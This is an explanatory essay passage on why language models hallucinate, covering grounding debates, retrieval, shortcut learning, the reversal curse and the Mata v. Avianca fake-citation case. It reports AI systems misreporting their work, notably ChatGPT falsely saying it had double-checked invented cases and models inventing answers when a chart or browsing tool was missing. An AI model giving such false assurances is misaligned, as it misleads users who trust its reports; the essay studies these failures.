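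A small experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) shows that a model can also decline a question it is able to answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally gives the square root of 27 as 3√3. When instructed that it was a preschool student, it replied "I don't know!" and suggested playing with blocks. Features for young children activated a path towards "I don't know", and a feature for problems that are hard to solve added to the effect. Under the same instructions, the model did give the square root of 25, a question that did not activate the difficulty feature.

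Anthropic presents this as a preliminary result from a single case. But it shows that an active "I don't know" feature doesn't prove the model lacks the fact, because the role the model is playing and the apparent difficulty of the problem can also affect the feature.

### Do these signals change what a model says?

A probe shows only that information is present in the model's internal states, and the model may not use it. The steering experiments are better evidence of use, because changing the features changed the replies.

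Research suggests that reasoning models often make little use of internal signals about whether their answers are correct. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Probes can read whether an answer is correct from certain layers of these models, and the signal is closely related to reflection, in which a model rechecks its work. Researchers have also found directions in the internal states that control how much a model reflects. But one study in the review found that reflection rarely changes the model's answer. Writing a chain of thought can also make hallucination detectors less reliable, so a long period of apparent checking doesn't guarantee that the model has used the signal.

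Yu and colleagues likewise warn that a system may register its uncertainty and still give an answer it should have checked or withheld. The models Wang and colleagues tested, for example, kept answering even when their stated confidence was too low to justify an answer.

Post-training may be able to strengthen the connection. Ferrando and colleagues found their features in Gemma's base model, and the same features controlled whether the chatbot version declined to answer. This suggests that post-training reused an existing signal instead of creating one. Training that rewards abstention could build on the same signal, but if the signal tracks how familiar a name is, the model would still be prone to invent a paper by Karpathy.

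## Does the lack of contact with the physical world explain hallucination?

A text-trained model learns about Andrej Karpathy only from text, and some critics think this causes hallucination. A person can check whether a cup is empty by looking inside, but a text-trained model can only compare the claim with more text. If the critics are right, we should expect false statements from any system that learns words without contact with the things they refer to.

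### Words defined by other words

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out the classic version of this argument in 1990, calling it the "symbol grounding problem". He asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything in themselves, and not just to the people who read them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. The learner can look up any string of characters but finds only more characters. After years of study, they might know which strings appear together but not which one refers to horses.

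Harnad's solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), he thought a system first had to tell sensory inputs apart and sort them into categories. The names of those categories would give it a basic vocabulary, and it could build the rest of the language by combining them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, for example, can learn what a zebra is from a definition.

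Harnad wrote about programs that follow explicit rules for handling symbols. Language models instead turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects how people use the token. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that vectors don't solve the problem, because the numbers also come from patterns in text.

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models with a thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and sends its own replies. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so using the word "coconut" well wouldn't help it pick one out.

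Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when an islander asked questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. This is evidence against Bender and Koller's prediction, but not against their claim about meaning, since an octopus that was good enough at predicting replies would also give plausible answers.

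### From "no reference" to "no way to check"

These arguments are about meaning, so it takes some extra steps to turn them into an explanation of false statements:

1. A text-trained model learns which statements resemble its training text.
2. A false statement can resemble that text as closely as a true one.
3. To tell the two apart, the model would need evidence from outside the text.
4. It has no such evidence, so it will write some of the false statements.

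Suppose an islander asks whether the coconuts on the north beach are ripe. "Yes" and "no" both fit the earlier messages. The other islander could walk over and look, but the octopus can only send a reply that sounds right.

The third step holds for the coconuts but not for every claim. A model can find a mistake in a sum, or a contradiction between two paragraphs, without evidence from outside the text. The fourth step leaves out abstention, since the octopus could reply that it hasn't seen the beach. Its lack of contact with the beach explains why it doesn't know whether the coconuts are ripe, but not why it answers anyway.

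Referring to something is also different from being able to check claims about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that most people have never been in contact with enriched uranium but can still refer to it. Few of them could test whether their statements about it are true.

### Can a model have meaning without perception?

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that words get their meaning from the objects they refer to. We understand "justice" although it refers to no object, and "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine can exist. We could also recognise a postage stamp made of clear glass, or one that existed only online, because we know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. Piantadosi and Hill think that most of a word's meaning comes from relations like these, and that a model can learn many of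 them from text.

They compare learning human concepts from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. The movements contain information about gravity because gravity produced them, and text contains information about human concepts for the same reason. They accept that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like, but compare it to a person who knows a lot about water without knowing that it is H₂O.

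Experiments on text-trained models support part of this view. Coelho Mollo and Millière review several:

- Liétard and others (2021) found that they could predict the GPS coordinates of cities, and which countries share a border, from models' internal representations. The predictions were better than chance for every model, and better for larger models.
- Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 a few colour names with their RGB codes, the numbers that define a colour on a screen. It could then produce codes for related colours that weren't among the examples. It also learned words such as "left" and "north" from small grids of text characters and applied them to new grids, including rotated ones.
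- Li and others (2023) compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images. A simple linear mapping could translate between the two kinds of representation, and the match improved as the models grew.

These models are old, but they show that a model can learn something about the layout of the physical world from text. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think a matching layout is enough for reference, because finding some mapping between two sets of things is trivial. A model can also learn the rough layout without most of the details, so it may place Lyon correctly in relation to Paris and still make up the address of a restaurant in Lyon.

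Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the requirement that words refer to things in the world, but argue that some language models meet it. First, they argue that people who had contact with the world wrote the training text, so the model is connected to the world through their testimony, like someone who has only read about uranium. Second, they argue that when human raters rank a model's answers partly by truthfulness, training gives the model the function of producing true statements. They compare this to evolution giving certain neurons in the visual system the function of detecting edges.

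One objection to the second part is that raters can only reward what they believe is true. If they miss a convincing falsehood, they reward it as they would a fact, so the model's function might be to produce statements that people accept.

Even if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that a language model's words can refer to things in the world, the model could still hallucinate. They write that its accuracy is irrelevant to their argument, because a representation can often be wrong. For example, a prey animal may react to many predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does it less harm than a missed predator, but its alarm still represents predators.

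A lack of reference also can't explain why a model gets some facts right and others wrong. If its words referred to nothing, that would apply equally to Einstein's birthday, which it gets right, and Adam Kalai's, which it gets wrong. The difference is that Einstein's birthday appears in far more texts.

### What text-trained models miss

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a human concept a model can learn from text. They used two existing surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants, in which people had rated words on 18 features. For "flower", for example, people rated how emotionally arousing it is and how much they experience it by smell and through movements of the torso. The researchers gave four models the same instructions for about 4,442 words.

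They then compared each model's ratings with those of individual people, using how well people agreed with one another as a benchmark. The table shows on how many features they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

| Type of feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not directly about the senses or movement, such as emotion and size (7) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
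| Sensory, such as smell and touch (6) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement, such as use of the hands or torso (5) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. The newer models tended to improve most on features that people associate with vision. The strength of that association explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26% in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

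This suggests that images helped, but the models also differed in other ways. GPT-4 agreed with people about taste almost as well as people agreed with one another, although it had never tasted anything. Gemini, which had also trained on images, did far worse. GPT-4's text training or size may therefore account for some of its advantage.

All four models are now old, and a newer one might match people more closely. The results still support a limited version of the critics' argument, because text seems to be a poor source of information about movement and sensation. Xu and colleagues suggest this may be partly because people write about movement less often. But none of the 18 features involves a date, a name or a reference, and misjudging how much a flower involves the torso is a different kind of error from making up a fact, such as a court case.

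### Questions about images that aren't there

If a lack of perception were the main cause of hallucination, models that can process images should hallucinate much less, at least about images. OpenAI tested something close to this by asking models questions from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from research papers, with all the charts removed. The right response was to point out that there was no chart. *Introducing GPT-5* reports that o3, a reasoning model that can process images, still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning.

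OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a likely cause of the improvement. During training, OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that it couldn't complete, including questions with important content removed, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. GPT-5 differed from o3 in other ways too, but this training targeted the behaviour that the test measures. Better image recognition can't explain the improvement, because the models had no images to look at.

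The improvement didn't last. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers the reasoning versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the results depend on how strictly the prompt restricts the form of the answer:

| Model | Lenient prompts | Strict prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.1% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 88.8% |

With strict prompts, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than o3 did on the original test. OpenAI attributes this partly to instructions such as "Only output an integer", which a model must disobey to explain that the chart is missing. Such instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose by 20 percentage points with lenient prompts. The earlier 9% for GPT-5 wasn't split by type of prompt, so the increase from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 could partly reflect a change in the test.

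These answers show that a model with vision can answer from the wording of a question alone. A question about the highest point on a curve implies that there is a curve, and may suggest a plausible range of values. OpenAI classifies the answers as "deception", but they aren't evidence of an intention to mislead.

GPT-5's training helped much less with missing facts. OpenAI found that, without web access, GPT-5 with reasoning got 40% of SimpleQA questions wrong, compared with 46% for o3, while their accuracy was almost the same, at 55% and 54%. A missing chart is probably easier to detect than a missing fact, because the model's input either contains an image or doesn't, but nothing in a question about an obscure person shows whether the answer was in the training text.

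### Which claims could perception correct?

Different false claims need different kinds of evidence to correct them:

| False claim | What could correct it |
|---|---|
| A steel ball and a feather fall at the same speed in air | Dropping them |
| The kitchen light is off, when it is on | A camera or light sensor |
| Adam Kalai was born on 3 July | A birth record, or someone who knows the date |
| A court ruled for the tenant in a case that doesn't exist | The court's records |
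| DEEPSEEK contains two Ds | Counting the letters |

Having a body doesn't help much with questions such as when Kalai was born. A robot with excellent eyesight could watch him for a month without finding out, and it couldn't work out the date from general knowledge about the world, because birthdays are arbitrary facts. Kalai himself can't remember his birth, so he must have learned the date from his family or from documents. People do better than language models on such questions when they have access to a record or admit that they don't know.

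Perception would be more useful for facts nobody has written down, such as whether a particular wardrobe will fit through a particular door. It could also correct mistaken beliefs about how objects behave, although a physics textbook can too.

Most of the falsehoods in benchmarks and court filings are about names, dates and documents, so a lack of contact with the physical world probably explains few of them. But models could be making many physical errors that benchmarks don't measure, because advice about how to hold a chisel is harder to grade than a date or a citation.

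### Grounding a model in documents

Developers often use "grounding" in a more modest sense than Harnad did, to mean connecting a model to a source of information. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this epistemic grounding. An early example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that searched a database of medical rules to diagnose blood infections. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think a database solves the philosophical problem, because its contents are also symbols that need a connection to the world. But a database of birth records could settle a dispute about a birthday even if the philosophical problem remains unsolved.

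Language models get this kind of grounding through retrieval, which usually works as follows:

1. The system turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. A search program looks for documents that share words with a query, or whose vectors are close to the query's vector.
3. The software adds the best passages to the model's input.
4. The model writes an answer, usually with links to the passages.

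The model can use a document published after its training ended, without any change to its weights, when passages from it are included in the prompt. The passages change the probabilities of the next tokens, so a date that appears in one of them becomes much more likely. But what the model learned in training still affects those probabilities, so the answer can differ from the passages.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to search for a case in which a court ordered a landlord to return a deposit within 14 days. The search might miss the case, or find one that a higher court has since overturned. It might also find a real case about deposits in which the court ruled on something else, such as who should pay for a broken window. If the model cites that case for the 14-day rule, a tenant who checks only that the case exists won't notice the error.

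This last kind of failure is common. On HalluHard, search removed most of the invented references but left many claims that the cited source didn't support. The wording of the question may contribute. It describes the ruling the user hopes to find, and the model can repeat that description and attribute it to the nearest case.

Error rates are much lower on ordinary questions. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that, on prompts representing typical ChatGPT use, 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, compared with 4.5% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The share of replies with at least one major error was 22.0% for o3 and 4.8% for GPT-5. Both models could search the web, so access to documents can't account for the difference.

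OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2, with reasoning and web access, got fewer than 1% of claims wrong in each of five fields, including law and academic essays. HalluHard gave far higher rates for the same model, partly because its questions cover more obscure subjects and partly because even a correct claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it. OpenAI also relies on an automated grader. When OpenAI checked the grader used for GPT-5, human reviewers agreed with its verdicts on individual claims only 75% of the time.

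How much a model gains from search depends on the question. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do*, which reprints part of a report from *Nature*, gives OpenAI's results for long answers about people and places. GPT-5's error rate was 0.8% with web access and 1.4% without it, while o3's was 5.1% with access and 7.9% without. GPT-5 therefore made fewer errors from memory than o3 did with the web. GPT-5 did much worse on citations, where a researcher quoted in the same report found that it got 39% wrong without internet access.

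Retrieval can also fail completely, and the model then has to report that it found nothing. OpenAI tested this by asking questions that required browsing, with a browsing tool that always returned an error. It classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, a category that includes made-up answers. The rate fell to 11% for GPT-5 and was still about 9% for GPT-5.2.

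## When does a model take a shortcut instead of reasoning?

A model can also get a question wrong when its training text, or the question itself, contains all the information needed to answer it. This can happen when the model relies on a shortcut, a surface pattern that often gives the right answer without the reasoning the task calls for.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as rules that work on new examples that resemble the training examples but fail on examples that differ systematically. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but when the layout changed, it did no better than random guessing.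 It had learned the positions instead of the shapes, and nothing in the training pictures showed which mattered.

Large collections of real data contain similar patterns. Cows usually stand on grass, so a program that detects grass can seem to recognise cows until someone shows it a picture of a cow on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues argue that more data doesn't reliably remove such shortcuts, because many of them reflect how the world is.

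### How a common pairing produces a confident error

Suppose a little-known songwriter wrote a famous singer's biggest hit. In the training text, the song's title appears with the singer's name 1,000 times and with the songwriter's name 10 times. If someone asks who wrote the song, a model that picks the name most often paired with the title will name the singer. The same rule gives the right answer when singers write their own songs, so training may preserve it.

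This error has a different cause from a made-up birthday, because the training text did contain the correct fact, ten times. The model also concentrates its probability on one wrong answer instead of spreading it over many. If its probabilities matched the counts, it would give the singer about 99%, so semantic entropy would miss the mistake.

Claude 3.5 Haiku may have taken a shortcut when it credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper from his field that other people wrote.

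McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, use Bayes' rule to explain why common text has this pull. The probability of an answer, given a question, is proportional to:

P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor is how well the answer fits the question, and the second is how common the answer is in text generally. If a question has only one right answer and the model can work it out exactly, the first factor is zero for all the wrong answers, so it doesn't matter how common they are. But a model's estimate of the first factor is rarely that exact.

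In one test, GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters, but it also answered "30" when there were 29. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29. Suppose the model's rough estimate gives 29 a fit of 0.6 and 30 a fit of 0.4, and that 30 is three times as common. Multiplying each fit by how common the number is gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for 29 and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for 30. The model would then answer "30" two-thirds of the time, even though 29 fits the letters better. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should follow this pattern, not that models carry out this calculation.

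### The same task with likely and unlikely answers

They tested this prediction on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mostly with tasks that a simple procedure can solve regardless of the words involved. One such task is decoding a shift cipher by moving each letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet.

The researchers took ordinary sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones to get "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", then shuffled the words to make the sentences even less likely. Someone who knows the code's rule should be able to decode all three versions. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences but only 13% of the least likely ones. When asked to reverse the order of a series of words, it was 97% accurate if the result was a likely sentence and 53% accurate if it was an unlikely one.

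Rare tasks were also harder than common ones. People in online forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, which makes it over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. From a shift of 12, it incorrectly produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Both outputs are fluent English, so a reader who can't decode the message can't tell which is wrong.

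The same effect appeared in arithmetic. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the steps for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of the correct answer, 490.2.

Tokens probably don't explain the cipher results, because GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of the 1,000 words in a separate test. But the researchers mostly didn't prompt the models to reason step by step. They claim only that unlikely answers and rare tasks are harder for language models, not that the models can't handle them.

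In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and found large improvements on rare tasks. For example, o1-preview formed acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare task, with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters.

On the shift cipher, o1 was still more accurate for more likely sentences, with accuracy ranging from 47% for the least likely to 92% for the most likely. It did about as well on the least likely sentences as GPT-4 had on the likely ones, but the gap in accuracy between likely and unlikely sentences was no smaller than GPT-4's.

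The performance gap between common and rare tasks also returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It also wrote more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely, even though the procedure was the same. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid the problem by running code for such tasks, since code isn't affected by how common the answer is.

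### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, is so popular that some of its questions may have ended up in training text. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models depend on the exact questions. It turns 100 of them into templates and generates 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers but the same reasoning steps.

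They also made two kinds of longer question. One added clauses that affect the answer. For example, a question about the cost of a phone call gained an extra price band and a discount for large bills. The other added a clause that sounds relevant but changes nothing:

> Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. How many does he have?

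The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B (chat version) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
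| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The evidence from new names and numbers is weak. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and o1-mini's rose. Even the larger drops are uncertain, because the original scores come from only 100 questions. On that many questions, a model that is right 90% of the time will typically score about three points above or below 90% by chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a statistical test that treats the original score as exact, and they concede that the drop isn't significant under the test their critics prefer.

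The scores with the irrelevant clause are better evidence of shortcuts than the third set, because the calculation stays the same and yet every model in the table lost at least 15 points compared with the version that had only new names and numbers. The researchers suggest that models had learned to turn certain phrases into operations, such as treating "discount" as multiplication whatever the context. The third set of scores doesn't show that the models used shortcuts, because relevant clauses make a question harder for anyone.

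Another explanation is that school problems rarely contain useless information, so a reader could reasonably suspect that the small kiwis don't count. This explanation is less convincing for some of the other questions. One was about how much Liam should pay now for school supplies, and included the detail that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off the current prices and answered $261.90, when the listed prices add up to $291.

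Even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause, some models' scores barely changed, although a few weaker models improved a lot.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model that subtracted any number it found in a clause beginning with "but" would get the kiwi question wrong. If the question instead said "but he gave five of Sunday's kiwis away", the same bad rule would produce the right answer, 185.

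On a test where every such clause requires subtraction, this model would score 100%, the same as a model that works out what each clause means. Accuracy measures only whether the final answers are correct, so the score doesn't reveal the shortcut unless the test includes a question on which the two methods give different answers. Ordinary test sets often lack such questions because developers tend to draw test and training examples from the same source.

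Geirhos and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a program seemed to detect pneumonia from X-rays at several hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token in the image, and some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. Because its accuracy was high, researchers noticed the problem only when they tested it on X-rays from new hospitals.

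A language model's written steps don't reliably show which method it used. Yu and colleagues note that a right answer can follow unsupported reasoning, and tidy steps can also hide a shortcut. A more direct test is to change the question in a way that should alter the answer, or in a way that should not, and check whether the model's answer changes only when it should.

### Facts that work in only one direction

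GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, it failed to name him. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that this problem was general. GPT-4 was asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities and succeeded 79% of the time. When it was then given the parents it had named correctly and asked for their child, it succeeded for only 33%, even with ten attempts at each question.

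These failures can't be due to missing facts, since GPT-4 had just given the same facts when asked for the parent instead of the child. Training to protect people's privacy might have made it less likely to answer, but Meta's Llama 1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

To control what the models had read, the researchers trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The training text had 30 rewordings of each fact, always in the same order:

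| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the model had learned a fact with the name first, it gave the correct name no more probability in the reverse question than a random name from the same set. Training it on other facts that appeared in both orders didn't help.

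Pretraining probably explains why a model can name Tom Cruise's mother but fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. It raises the probability of "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after text about Cruise's mother, but it doesn't have to change what the model predicts after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is". No misleading pattern points to a wrong answer, so this isn't quite a shortcut. But a model that answers anyway has to guess, and it may then state a falsehood about a fact it can recall when the question is asked in the other direction.

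The reversal curse depends on how the model learns. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM and 0% for Llama, which has a different training objective. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed questions. Users can more simply put the fact in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues found that models can easily reverse a fact that appears there, so retrieval should help whenever it finds the right document.

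The order of information within a prompt can also matter. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) cites research by Chen and others in which models did best when the premises appeared in the order the reasoning required them. It also warns that a prompt asking for the conclusion first makes a model commit to an answer before writing any reasoning.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

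In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that even reasoning models fail completely once a problem becomes complex enough. They tested models on four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying people across a river.

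The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each level of difficulty and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. On easy puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on the hardest ones, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to around zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

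The researchers gave the models the solution method in the prompt for two of the puzzles, and it made almost no difference. They took this as a sign that the models have trouble following logical steps, not just finding them.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the design of the tests caused much of the apparent collapse. His clearest point is that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, yet the researchers counted every attempt as a failure. Lawsen suggests that models scored zero for correctly recognising this, but he gives no example of a model doing so.

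Lawsen also argues that models cut long answers short. In one replication, a model solving the Tower of Hanoi wrote that it would stop listing moves to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, the models he tried were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. He admits he ran too few trials for a firm result. Programs for this puzzle are also common in textbooks, so a model may be able to reproduce one from memory.

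The token limit itself can't explain the collapse. Lawsen estimates about ten tokens per move, so the full list of moves would fit within 64,000 tokens for up to 12 disks, and he acknowledges that most models failed before nine. But small slips could explain some of it. If each token has probability *p* of being right and the answer has *T* tokens, the chance of a perfect answer is *p*ᵀ, assuming that the slips are independent and the model never corrects them:

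| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Perfect answers if *p* = 99.99% | Perfect answers if *p* = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | under 0.01% |

A model that makes one error per thousand tokens would therefore seem to collapse at around eight disks, even if it had the right method. That would also explain why supplying the method didn't help. Lawsen warns against treating this formula as a fixed limit, because models can adapt, for instance by writing a program instead.

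One of Apple's results holds up despite all of these objections. With three pairs of people, the river puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a mistake after about four. The same model almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. Answer length can't explain this difference, and both puzzles are solvable. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of the river puzzle are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples in training. If so, familiarity predicted success better than the number of steps did, as with the ciphers.

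The dispute therefore casts doubt on the claim of a general collapse, but not on the evidence that these models reasoned unevenly. Lawsen's reply is also informal, and he credits most of the writing to Claude Opus, a model from the same company as one of those tested.

### Reasoning beyond familiar examples

Hu and colleagues cite research by Palod and others which found that the length of a chain of thought often reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data rather than how much computation it needs. The extra tokens that o1 wrote for unlikely cipher answers fit this finding. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has recognised a harder problem.

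Training can make reasoning carry over better to new problems. Hu and colleagues review experiments on artificial tasks in which researchers fine-tuned models on either separate basic skills or complete chains of reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. Models trained on separate skills could handle unfamiliar kinds of problem, while those trained on complete chains still generalised poorly. A model may therefore need practice in combining steps, since copying whole solutions can teach it the form of an argument without teaching it to build a new one.

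The models in the cipher, kiwi, reversal and puzzle tests all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how often 2026 models make the same mistakes. The improvement from GPT-4 to o1 on rare tasks suggests that some of these failures have become less common. But in late 2025, GPT-5.2 still answered many questions about missing charts from the wording alone.

Repeating the old tests on new models would give only a partial answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and the questions generated from them, so later models may have trained on them. A model could learn to ignore the size of Oliver's kiwis and still subtract a number it shouldn't in a question about an invoice. A convincing test would need questions written after the model's training ended, in which the familiar pattern and the correct reasoning lead to different answers.

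## Why does a model defend a claim it has made up?

A model that makes up a fact may support it with more false statements, and may insist on it when a user doubts it. In the best-known example, a lawyer in the New York lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca* asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether the court cases it had made up were real, and it replied that they were.

### A case that never existed

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca responded that he had missed the two-year deadline for such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline, but his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine.

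Judge Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) reproduces some of the prompts. Schwartz began by telling ChatGPT to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant", where "tolled" means paused. ChatGPT supported that position without citing a case. When he asked for case law, and then for more, ChatGPT made up cases to match.

One of them was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision by a federal appeals court. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find it, so the court ordered Mata's side to produce a copy. Schwartz asked ChatGPT for the text and received what looked like an excerpt. It began with a woman suing over the death of George Varghese, then turned into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight. It also cited at least four other cases that didn't exist. Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited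 itself as a precedent.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, according to Mondaq, which reprints part of the exchange. When he asked for the source, ChatGPT apologised for "the confusion earlier" and said that, "upon double-checking", the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases. It gave similar assurances about the other cases. The clerk of the appeals court later confirmed that nobody named Varghese had been a party to a case there since at least 2010.

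ChatGPT had not double-checked anything, and Willison (2023) points out in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* that it had no means of doing so. He suggests that people often answer "are you sure?" with "yes, I double-checked", so a model trained on human conversations is likely to produce the same answer.

We don't know whether these assurances misled Schwartz, because he gave two accounts of when he asked for them. In his May *Affidavit* (2023), he stated that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability" of its content, which implied that he had relied on its assurances. In a June declaration, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, he said he had asked only after the judge questioned the cases in May, when he already suspected that *Varghese* was fake. Castel found that Schwartz and a colleague had acted in bad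 faith, and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

When Willison asked ChatGPT for a summary of *Varghese* in late May 2023, it sometimes produced a realistic fake and sometimes replied that it could find no information about the case. OpenAI may have changed the model since Schwartz used it, but Willison's results suggest that whether ChatGPT defended the case depended partly on chance and on what the conversation already contained.

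### How an answer shapes its own justification

Because each token depends on those already written, an answer that comes first affects the explanation that follows. The probability of the whole reply is:

P(answer | question) × P(explanation | question, answer)

Suppose someone asks whether 9677 is a prime number, meaning it is divisible only by 1 and itself. The model gives "No" a probability of 55% and "Yes" 45%. If the software always picks the most likely token, the reply begins with "No". The text doesn't show that "Yes" had a probability of 45%, and the model has to continue a reply that already denies that 9677 is prime.

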